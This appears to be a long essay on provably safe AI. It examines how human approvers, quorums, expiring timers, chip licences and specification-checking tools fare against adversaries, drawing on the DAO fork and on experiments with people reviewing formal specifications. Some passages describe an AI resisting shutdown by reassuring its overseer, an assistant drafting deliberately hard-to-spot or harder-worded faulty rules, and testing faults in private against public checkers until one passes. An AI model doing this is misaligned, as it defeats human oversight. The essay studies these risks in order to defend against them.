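Some restrictions on H are harmless. A proof that a self-driving car will not hit a pedestrian has to assume a limit on how fast pedestrians can run, because otherwise only a parked car would pass. Assumptions about what people can physically do are much safer than assumptions about what they will agree to, because no AI can persuade a person to exceed their physical limits.

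People also choose ε, the risk threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. An adversary who persuades the public to tolerate a higher risk weakens the guarantee without changing any proof.

### Votes and quorums

If a meta-contract prescribes a vote, the voters can change the rules, and the proof covers only the voting procedure. If it requires every contract to respect local law, legislators can change what contracts may allow. The designers also have to decide who, if anyone, may change the meta-contract, which is the same dilemma they faced with the contracts.

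A correctly executed procedure can still produce a terrible result. Dalrymple's plan in *A list of core AI safety problems* would let stakeholders bring their own models and specifications, then search for a Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if the talks failed. The fallback, if they did fail, is that one randomly chosen person dictates the outcome. A reader objected that a few fanatics who wanted an AI to torture heretics could dominate the bargaining, because everyone else would concede a great deal to avoid the small chance of a fanatic becoming dictator. This could happen even if software computed the solution perfectly. A different fallback might avoid the problem, but somebody would have to choose it.

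The usual protection against one misled approver is to require several signatures. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that three of five approvers must sign, and that each independently approves a bad request 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least three of them approve it is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12 percent, some 43 times lower than with a single approver. But an adversary can keep asking, and over 1,000 such requests the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.00116)^1000, or about 69 percent. With a limit of ten requests it would be about 1.2 percent, so limiting attempts can matter as much as adding approvers.

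These figures no longer hold if the approvers make the same mistakes. If 5 percent of bad requests fool all five approvers and the rest fool none, 5 percent pass and the quorum adds no protection over a single approver. A mixture of shared and independent errors is more plausible. The third column of the table assumes that one bad request in a hundred comes with an argument that fools everyone, and that the approvers otherwise err independently. The last column assumes that each approver also wrongly refuses a sound request 5 percent of the time.

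| Signatures required | Bad request passes, independent errors | Bad request passes, some shared errors | Sound request passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 6% | 95% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 77% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates independent mistakes, but it barely reduces shared ones, and it blocks nearly a quarter of sound requests, some of which may be urgent repairs to a faulty rule. Five officials who consult the same AI assistant may be little better than one, so choosing approvers who rely on different advisers and evidence protects against shared mistakes better than adding approvers who rely on the same ones.

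In the nondeterministic model, a quorum adds no provable safety, because H includes the profile in which all five approvers sign. A quorum may still be an excellent safeguard, but showing that requires evidence about how people err, which a proof cannot supply.

### A timer instead of a button

A shutdown button works only if someone decides to press it. An AI system that cannot achieve its goal once it is off has a reason to keep the button from being pressed, and it could do so by convincing the person in charge that all is well. Dalrymple's plan replaces the button with a timer, so that each policy stops after a set period whether or not anyone wants it to.

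With a button, an adversary only has to keep people complacent, because the system runs until someone presses it. The timer stops the system without anyone acting, so the adversary needs people's active consent to a successor. A proof can cover this stop for every behavior profile, provided that nobody can extend the period. Dalrymple adds that a short life gives the system less reason to seek power, since the power would have to be useful before the time ran out.

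Running a policy for only a short time also limits the damage from a faulty world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for a policy that provably satisfies its specification relative to the model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an invented ε of 0.1 percent a day, the bound is 97 percent for 30 days and 37 percent for 1,000 days. Running one 30-day policy after another for three years brings back most of the risk, unless people correct the model between runs.

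The timer does not help if a policy goes wrong on its first day, because people without a stop button would have to wait for the timer to run out. The definition of stopping must also cover what the policy leaves behind, such as a copy of itself on another machine. The proof covers the end of each run, but people still approve the next policy, and the last one will have been influencing them for the whole period.

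### Chips whose rules a quorum can change

The most detailed designs for changeable rules come from a three-part study of AI chips commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auxiliary computer that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could enforce rules such as a limit on the computation used to train a single model. The scheme was still a proposal in April 2026. That month, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggested starting with three minimal rules and warned that older chips without such controls would stay in use for a substantial transition period.

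*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the processor would accept a new rule. The processor computes a hash of the update, which is a short digital fingerprint, and checks each signature against that hash and a stored list of authorized signers. It ignores duplicates and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures from the n people or bodies on the list. Small adjustments within a preset range might need only a simple majority, while changes to the whole system might need a larger one. A proof could cover every step of this process, but not the signers' judgement in approving the update.

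An update may also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, so approvers who are misled once could hand over control of every later decision. The arithmetic above understates this danger because it treats each bad approval as a single exception.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) favor requiring every approver to sign a rule change under agreements between countries. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would build their cryptographic keys into the processor. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current version if talks on a new one failed. As with Dalrymple's timer, inaction would lead to a stop. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring license the only reliable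 remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any shutdown message.

Requiring unanimity makes it as hard to add a necessary rule as to slip in a bad one, so the approver most willing to take risks determines how cautious the system can be. If a change needs only k of n votes, a state must hold more than n − k votes to block it alone, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on that power.

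They also found a loophole in extensions. All the approvers might sign a stricter rule, and then a few of them could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in their own data centers. The chips there could not detect that a stricter rule existed. Keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs might close this loophole, because the device would not approve two conflicting versions.

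Dalrymple's original idea for these chips included permanent restrictions on future rules, so that no update could, for example, make a chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Designers would have to formally define notions such as "backdoor", enforce the definitions in a bottom layer of code that nobody could update, and get that layer right the first time. A guaranteed minimum of computing that no authority could take away has the same drawback. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security hole in the code for it without the cooperation of the chips' users.

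A simpler restriction is a ratchet that only lets the rules become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie discuss it as a way to protect chip owners from abusive authorities, but it does not protect against an AI that argues for more freedom. A ratchet that only lets the rules become stricter would protect against that, but it would also make every mistaken ban permanent.

A system can also combine a fixed limit with changeable rules beneath it. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a scheme in which an authority signs licenses that each grant a computing budget, and the chip enforces a maximum that no license can exceed. An adversary who deceives the holder of the signing key can obtain any budget up to the maximum but nothing above it. A proof that the chip enforces the maximum would therefore hold even if the key holder were deceived. It would not cover much, because a chip can measure how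 much computation it has done but not whether the result was harmful. A fixed maximum also becomes less useful over time. Aarne and Petrie point out that better algorithms could eventually make computations below a fixed threshold dangerous.

### The DAO fork

In 2016 Ethereum's users had to decide whether to make an exception to rules that were supposed to allow none. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It runs smart contracts, programs that hold and move its currency, ether, and that the network executes exactly as written. Tegmark and Omohundro describe their provable contracts as a generalization of smart contracts.

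The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, it raised 12.7 million ether from 11,000 investors, worth about $150 million at the time and 14 percent of all ether in existence. On June 17, 2016, an attacker began to drain it. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained the method that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). The attacker called the function for splitting off from the fund, then called it again from inside the first call, collecting ether many times in a single transaction. This worked because the contract paid out before it recorded the payment, so the old balance was still in place for each repeated call.

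The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $60 million. The network executed the contract correctly throughout, so a proof of correct execution would have been valid but would not have prevented the investors' losses.

The ether had gone into a second fund, and the attacker could not withdraw it immediately, which left time for debate. A week after the attack, Szilágyi (2016) reported in *DAO Wars* that people disagreed even over whether there was a problem to fix. Friendly hackers tried to take the money back and partly succeeded (Fortune, 2016). The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's software that can split the ledger in two if some operators refuse it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, declined to decide. Its developer Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and turned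 to the community.

Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87 percent of the vote in a poll of ether holders favored the fork at the last count. On July 20 the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that roughly 85 percent of miners, who add new entries to the ledger, adopted the change. On July 26 the foundation committed its resources to the forked ledger, citing the poll and the number of services that had adopted the fork (Buterin, 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*).

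The case for the reversal was strong. No investor had meant to let a stranger empty the fund, so the code plainly did not match what investors intended. The attacker had not yet been able to spend the ether, so the fork could return it without taking it from innocent recipients. Anyone could inspect the transactions on the public ledger, and people who objected could keep running the old software.

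Some users rejected the fork and kept the original ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence defended a blockchain "free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". A majority that can reverse a theft can also reverse a lawful payment, so after the fork, anyone relying on a contract's code also had to consider whether enough people might object to the result.

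The fork was justified as a remedy for this loss, and it worked. But it is a worrying precedent for provable contracts, because nothing in the procedure tested whether an emergency was genuine. The voters happened to be right about the facts, but an adversary who fabricated an equally convincing emergency could have won the same vote. The episode also casts doubt on whether software can contain an unchangeable rule. The contract had no provision for reversing the withdrawals, so people replaced the software it ran on. Sealed chips would make this harder, but Petrie and colleagues concede that states able to manufacture chips could gradually leave an agreement by making new ones without the controls.

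Ethereum's users have been reluctant to repeat the exception. They did not fork after a later failure locked up 513,774 ether. Blockworks reports that Buterin has since warned against relying on the community to rescue systems that seem too big to fail.

Developers have instead written explicit rules for exceptions into rollups, systems that process transactions outside the main Ethereum ledger and use a proof system to check the results. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) classifies rollups by when a security council may override the proof system. At stage 0, a simple majority of the council can override it, so the proofs are only advisory. At stage 1, an override takes 75 percent of the members and at least six out of eight, and enough members to block one must come from outside the organization behind the rollup. If each member independently made the wrong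 choice 5 percent of the time, six of eight would agree on a bad override about once in 2.5 million requests. Coinlive's summary of the essay includes Buterin's caveat that members can also fail together, for example by colluding or by being hacked in the same way.

At Stage 2, not even a unanimous council may override code that is free of bugs, according to the criteria quoted in Optimism's *The endgame for decentralization in the OP ecosystem is Stage 2*. One way to meet these criteria is to run two independent proof systems and let the council step in only when they disagree. An adversary would then gain nothing by persuading the council while the two systems agreed. But this rule would not have helped the DAO's investors, because both systems would have confirmed that the withdrawals followed the contract's code, and the council would have had no power to return the money.

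## Experiments on people who check formal specifications

The 5 percent error rate used earlier for approvers was invented. Researchers have measured real error rates by showing people small formal specifications and asking whether they match a stated intent. In most of these experiments, people were wrong far more than 5 percent of the time. These results matter to provable safety because it relies on people to read and audit specifications.

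### A game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time. Here is a small rule of this kind, made up for illustration:

G[0,40](safe) ∧ F[0,20](flag) ∧ F[0,40](home)

G, for "globally", means at every step in the bracketed interval, and F, for "finally", means at some step in it. The robot must therefore stay safe from step 0 to step 40, be at the flag at some point by step 20, and be at home at some point by step 40. A robot that starts at home satisfies the last condition at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there, even though the formula looks like an instruction to fetch the flag. Putting one condition inside the other, as in F[0,20](flag ∧ F[0,20](home)), fixes this by requiring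 the robot to be at home within 20 steps after being at the flag.

In the experiment, the blue team won by bringing a flag home without running into the stationary red robots. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases. Every case had a starting map and a specification, and participants chose one of three answers: the specification guarantees a win, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still loses. A specification counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it won, which is also the standard for a safety specification. Participants first completed instructions and practice questions with feedback, and they earned more for each correct answer.

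Participants got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33 percent. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent, more than the average participant.

The unfamiliar symbols do not explain this. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Longer specifications were not significantly harder either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols.

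Participants erred toward approval. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Establishing that a specification is safe requires ruling out every losing plan, which is much more work.

Participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat better (correlation 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves familiar with the field were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Thirteen people are too few to settle much about experts, but an approver's confidence that a specification is correct is weak evidence that it is.

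Many researchers had assumed that people can read such rules. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that made the claim about people. Three cited social-science research in support, but none used it in their methods. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up at the same laboratory, tested whether people check specifications better when they have to show their work. In a simpler game, 55 adults each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group just answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid, and in one of these groups software rejected any route that broke the specification.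 The drawing groups took about twice as long and scored 66 and 67 percent, which was not significantly different from the 62 percent scored by the group that just answered. The overall score of 65 percent is less of an improvement on the earlier 45 percent than it looks, because guessing between two answers would score 50 percent on average.

The routes participants drew may explain why the exercise failed. When people wrongly approved an invalid specification, their winning routes often did satisfy it. But three such routes show only that the robot can win, and participants had to judge whether the specification guaranteed a win. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues did not find the earlier tendency toward approval, since participants did about equally well on valid and invalid specifications.

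### Readers with training

Most of these participants were members of the public, whereas the people approving a serious safety rule would presumably know the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who did. Two of the researchers had attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced linear temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic without the clock times. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

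Greenman and colleagues tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23 to 24 percent wrong and the researchers 15 percent. When writing formulas from English descriptions, the students got 47 percent wrong and the researchers 28 percent. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. The formula G(red ⇒ blue) requires a blue light to be on whenever a red one is. Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment and allows any combination of lights afterward. If a specification writer made this mistake in a safety rule, a proof that the device met the rule as written would cover only the first moment of its operation.

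Experience with a notation doesn't remove ordinary errors of reasoning. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998), in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 staff, students and professionals who had used Z, a notation for specifying software in logic and set theory, for an average of 4.6 years. One question described a nuclear reactor whose control program reports a status other than "OK" if the cooler's temperature exceeds a maximum. Participants were told that the status was not "OK" and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because something else may have caused the report, but people may be tempted to conclude that the temperature is too high.

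The forty participants in the experiment on if-then rules answered 85 percent of the reactor-type questions correctly. They did best, at 98 percent, when they only had to apply a rule forward, and worst, at 73 percent, when they had to resist concluding from "if p then q" and "not p" that q is false. Expertise helped, but several people often chose the same wrong answer. Shared errors like these make a quorum little better than a single approver, and Vinter and colleagues warn that a team may overlook them in peer review.

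Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, drew a more favorable conclusion from 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89 percent of the questions on mathematical symbols, 79 percent on if-then rules and 63 percent on incomplete operations. The researchers concluded that about two months of training is enough to understand specifications and that Vinter's findings do not necessarily hold. Siu and colleagues object that the best score was for recognizing symbols. The two sets of scores are fairly close, and the disagreement is largely about whether an error rate of 10 to 30 percent is good. That rate may be good for a course but would be alarming for people approving a rule that every DNA synthesizer must follow.

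The 63 percent matters more than the average. If a Z description of an operation leaves out a variable, the variable may have any value afterward. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students read the specifications like programs, in which a variable stays the same unless an instruction changes it. The students filled this gap with common sense, as people do with Smith's refrigerator contract, so a system could meet the specification while doing something they thought was impossible.

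### Specifications written by AI

Approvers will increasingly read specifications that an AI system drafted. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a series of short Python functions. Each came with an English description and an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's output. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong.

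The programmers approved 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. One programmer's approval is therefore weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of all assertions are correct, it raises the chance that a particular one is correct from 50 to about 59 percent.

The programmers leaned toward approval on average, but their judgments varied widely between functions. One function returns the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it looked plausible but kept any duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected the right answer for some inputs. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The pattern reversed for a function about matching parentheses, where 82 percent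 caught the incorrect assertion and only 18 percent accepted the correct one.

Kaufman and Murali preregistered the prediction that explanations in English would help, but even accurate explanations brought no significant improvement. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an accurate explanation and more confident than with no explanation. These results are evidence against the idea that an approver who can't follow a formula can rely on a plain summary of it. The programmers' experience did not predict their accuracy, unlike in the studies of temporal logic and Z in which expertise helped.

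The experiment counted an assertion as incorrect only if it rejected some correct output, which makes it too strict, whereas a dangerous safety specification is more often too weak. The best evidence on weak assertions comes from the programmers' ratings of how completely each assertion covered its function. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and Murali compared these ratings with the share of deliberately planted bugs that each assertion would catch, and found a correlation of only 0.18.

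Another ten programmers thought aloud while they worked. Many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This exposes a condition missing from the assertion if the description mentions it, but not if the people who wrote the description also forgot it.

Two small studies looked at people writing specifications with AI help. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), students used ChatGPT to write specifications in a notation called B. They did not trust it blindly, and those who used little of its output wrote better specifications, though perhaps the stronger students needed it less. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They succeeded on 85.7 percent of the tasks for which they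 had an AI tool, but the tasks came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, and someone specifying "do no harm" has no such tests.

### Easier forms of the question

People do better when they can judge concrete cases. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing among candidate specifications. Control groups read a list of candidates and picked one. For other groups, software selected examples on which the candidates differed, asked participants to judge them, and eliminated the candidates that conflicted with their judgements. Each group had 50 people.

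In one task, participants needed a regular expression, a compact formula for a pattern of text, that accepts valid calendar dates. None of the four candidates was correct. In the control group, 26 percent noticed this and 32 of the 50 people chose a wrong candidate. In the group that judged examples, about two-thirds rejected all four. On a policy for access to financial and legal documents, accuracy rose from 40 percent to between 66 and 70 percent. On several other tasks, the gain was too small to be statistically significant. Even among the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions, nobody got both of the two hardest problems right.

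Prasad and colleagues also tested three problems in linear temporal logic. Novices who judged examples ended with the right formula 56 percent of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic wrote the correct formula for the same problems 43 to 44 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because the trained people had to write the formula from scratch, but it suggests that knowing what one wants can matter more than knowing the notation.

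Judging examples helped here, although drawing them had not helped Hurley's participants. This is probably because Hurley's participants had to think of the revealing cases themselves and mostly thought of ordinary ones. People who are given selected examples don't have to search for the revealing cases, but they depend on whatever selects them.

The form of a specification also matters. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, found in an experiment with 215 people that they wrote more correct rules when they could use ready-made patterns than when they wrote raw temporal logic. Vinter and colleagues used their data to predict how much the wording of a single rule would matter. Their example is a missile system that reports either a hit or a miss:

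current ≠ target ⇒ report = Miss

report = Hit ⇒ current = target

The two lines are logically equivalent. Given a report of a hit, a reader should conclude from either line that the missile's position matches the target. Their model predicts that an expert fails to draw this conclusion about 4 percent of the time with the first wording and about 0.5 percent with the second. For a novice, the predicted failure rates are about 21 percent and 3 percent. A careful writer can help approvers by choosing the easier wording. An assistant trying to get a bad rule approved could choose the harder one without affecting any proof, since both have the same meaning.

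### From the laboratory to real approvers

Some features of these experiments make people look worse than real approvers would be. Most of the capture-the-flag players were new to formal methods, and all had a single session to learn an unfamiliar task. They worked alone, with only a small bonus at stake. The experts who specified seL4 had years for the task, and they could argue with colleagues, run simulations and prove that the specification had the consequences they expected. Siu and colleagues therefore decline to apply their 45 percent figure to real robots. They add that formal methods courses rarely teach people to look for ways around a rule, and suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and lawyers.

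Other features of the experiments make people look better at checking specifications. The specifications were tiny, with at most 97 symbols in the capture-the-flag studies and usually a single line in the Python study. The experimenters also stated the intent exactly, as the rules of a game or the description of a function, so nobody had to decide what counts as harm. Participants knew that some specifications were faulty, and in the two studies with the clearest lean toward approval, about half the specifications were. Reviewers who have seen a hundred sound specifications in a row will probably check the next one less carefully.

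Most importantly, nobody was trying to deceive the participants. The faults were ordinary mistakes by people and language models, and the experimenters did not choose them for being hard to see.

Suppose that three reviewers each catch 49 percent of faulty specifications, as the Python programmers did, and that any one of them can block adoption. If they err independently and all faults are equally hard to spot, a faulty specification gets past all three about 13 percent of the time. They also block about 60 percent of the sound ones. But an adversary who drafts the specification can choose the fault. If it were as hard to spot as the duplicated list items, which only 10 percent of readers caught, the same three reviewers would let it through about 73 percent of the time.

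## Tests of software that checks specifications against intent

Supporters of provable safety expect AI to help people find the many faults they miss. Dalrymple's plan has grown into a £59 million research initiative, also called Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the initiative's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann argues that as AI systems scale up the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to audit these carefully.

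Ammann lists six capabilities that the initiative wants to develop for this, from drafting specifications to monitoring running systems. Authoring, elicitation and auditing bear most directly on whether a specification matches the intent. Authoring tools should let people and AI systems draft specifications together, moving between plain language, diagrams and formulas. Elicitation tools should help people express requirements that they know only tacitly, or that no single group knows in full. Auditing tools should expose edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people have good grounds for trusting a specification. If all this works, Ammann expects that a small human team could steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents.

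ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered £14.2 million for these interfaces and the software behind them. ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from the initiative's other researchers. This is a weak test because people may like a tool that does not help them find faults. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study were as confident about the incorrect assertions they approved as about the correct ones. Several groups have now used a better test, which is to plant known faults and count how many the tool finds.

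### The user as the only judge of intent

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives that name to the translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. A colleague would ask which the user meant, but a language model tends to pick whichever reading its training data favors.

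Lahiri works at Microsoft Research on tools for closing this gap, but agrees with the regress argument that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". The tools are therefore designed to make good use of the user's attention. One tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, searches for inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say which output is right. For example, if the user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they correctly evaluated from 40 to 84 percent.

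That is a large gain, and it fits Prasad's finding that people do better with well-chosen examples than with formulas. But TiCoder bases its questions on disagreements among candidate programs, so its questions will not reveal a wrong assumption that all the programs share.

Software can also score a specification against examples whose right answers people already know. The specification should accept each right output and reject the same output after a small change. Lahiri describes a specification by GPT-4 for the task of finding shared elements. It required the result to contain no duplicates and to satisfy:

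for every x, x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

Expert reviewers had labeled this specification strong, but the empty list satisfies it, just as it satisfies the careless specification for sorting. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ fixes the fault, because the result must then contain every shared element. Automated scoring exposed the fault, and across the whole evaluation it found three specifications that people had mislabeled and two with copying errors.

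### What a verifier's acceptance is worth

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), which Lahiri co-wrote, applied this kind of scoring on a large scale. Six language models and two older tools wrote specifications for 782 Java methods, and a verifier accepted 14,936 of them as consistent with the code. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition, the clause that states what must be true of the output. The verifier accepted them because they set no requirement on the output for the code to violate. In another 5.6 percent, the model had altered the program, so the verifier checked the altered code instead of the original.

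Only 35.6 percent of the accepted specifications passed at least three-quarters of the checks on right outputs and at least three-quarters of those on wrong ones. The figure is approximate, since the automatic verdict matched that of two doctoral students on 67 of the 100 specifications they rated by hand.

Houdini, a tool that predates language models, had the best acceptance rate in one benchmark but wrote some of the worst specifications. It got a specification past the verifier for 94 percent of the methods. A specification's precondition states which inputs it covers, and its postcondition states what the output must satisfy. In 90.7 percent of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the postcondition never applied. Nobody designed Houdini to do this. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates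 the same flaw with a specification built to get perfect scores for telling right outputs from wrong ones while accepting none of the inputs it was supposed to cover. A DNA synthesizer could provably obey a safety rule with this flaw and still make anything, because the rule would not cover any order a customer could place.

Several of the language models in the large comparison are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Misu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 120 tasks from the harder benchmark. Only 34 percent of the specifications that the verifier accepted met the standard for right and wrong outputs. When Codex could see its scores while it worked, the share rose to 59 percent, measured on separate tests that it never saw.

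Feedback of this kind clearly helps, but it depends on a reference program that already does the right thing, because the researchers ran that program to learn which outputs were right. Software engineers replacing an old system may have such a program, but nobody has one for "do not harm humans".

### Translating specifications back into English

When there is no reference program, the best available statement of intent is usually the request in ordinary language. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, test a tool that compares a specification with that request in two steps:

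1. One language model reads the formal specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. This model never sees the request.
2. Another model, the judge, compares the description with the request. It decides whether they express the same guarantee and names any difference it finds.

In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array a and return the result as c. The specification required c to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which looks right at a glance because it removes one element from one end. The first model wrote that c contains all the elements of a except the last, and the judge pointed out that the request was to remove the first.

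Withholding the request from the first model makes it less likely to misread the formula as matching the request. When Amster and colleagues gave the model the request, the share of faulty specifications the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

The test set has 3,234 items. Each pairs an English requirement with a formal statement written in Dafny or for one of the proof checkers Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Most of the faulty items came from editing one side of a correct pair. About a third of all items are harmless rewrites, such as a formula with "and true" added, so a judge cannot do well just by detecting edits. The Dafny part includes 182 defective items, all of which Dafny's own verifier accepts.

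The table gives the average of the percentage of faithful specifications that the method accepted and the percentage of faulty ones that it disputed. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the formula | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
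| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of claimcheck's advantage over a single model with the same list comes from raising fewer false alarms. The share of faulty specifications it caught rose only slightly for Dafny, from 92.3 to 94.5 percent. For Lean it fell from 95.9 to 88.4 percent, so claimcheck missed almost three times as many faults as the single model. Despite the better average, the Lean result is worse for provable safety, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed fault in a safety rule may end up in every device that enforces the rule.

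The benefit also depends on how good the judge is. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the average for Lean rose from 54.7 percent in a single call to 82.2 percent with claimcheck. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, scored between 91 and 95 percent in a single call. When that call included the list, claimcheck scored within a point of the single call in all four languages, so the extra step did not improve the results. Amster and colleagues ran this comparison with a variant of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formula. With Claude as judge, that variant did somewhat worse than the standard version, so the standard version might still help a strong judge a little.

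These faults were easier to catch than the ones that matter most. All the specifications were short, most of the faulty items in Isabelle and Rocq stated the opposite of the theorem, and no one chose the faults to fool the tool. The code for claimcheck is public, so an adversary who drafts specifications could test faults in private until claimcheck missed one.

Amster and colleagues left out one group of 60 faulty Dafny items, in which someone had weakened the request and the specification together. The weakened request and specification often match, so "confirmed" would often be the correct result from claimcheck even though the specification is wrong. The same would happen if the people who wrote the request forgot a condition. If the designers of the Thule station had asked in plain English for a system that reports large objects rising over the horizon, claimcheck could have confirmed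 that their specification matched the request, even though the system would also report the moon.

### Requiring two formalizations to agree

A person can also ask a model to formalize the same request many times and keep the most common answer, but this fails when the model tends to repeat one mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Yihan Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The task was to find the largest position at which a list's entry is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. Only 5 of 30 attempts were correct, while 8 shared an error that allowed −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote would have chosen the error.

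Their remedy is to make the model express the request in two notations that break it up differently, in the hope that it won't make the same mistake in both:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. Software cuts the drafts into fragments, which become the building blocks of a new notation. It does this twice, cutting in different places. Each draft can be written in both notations, but its parts never fit together in the same pattern.
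3. The model formalizes the request ten times in each notation.
4. An automated solver compares the results. It accepts a specification only if it can prove it equivalent to one written in the other notation.

For a rule of the form p ⇒ q, for example, one notation might have a ready-made block "p ⇒ …" with one gap to fill, while the other has separate blocks for p, q and the arrow. Dai and colleagues call such pairs contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

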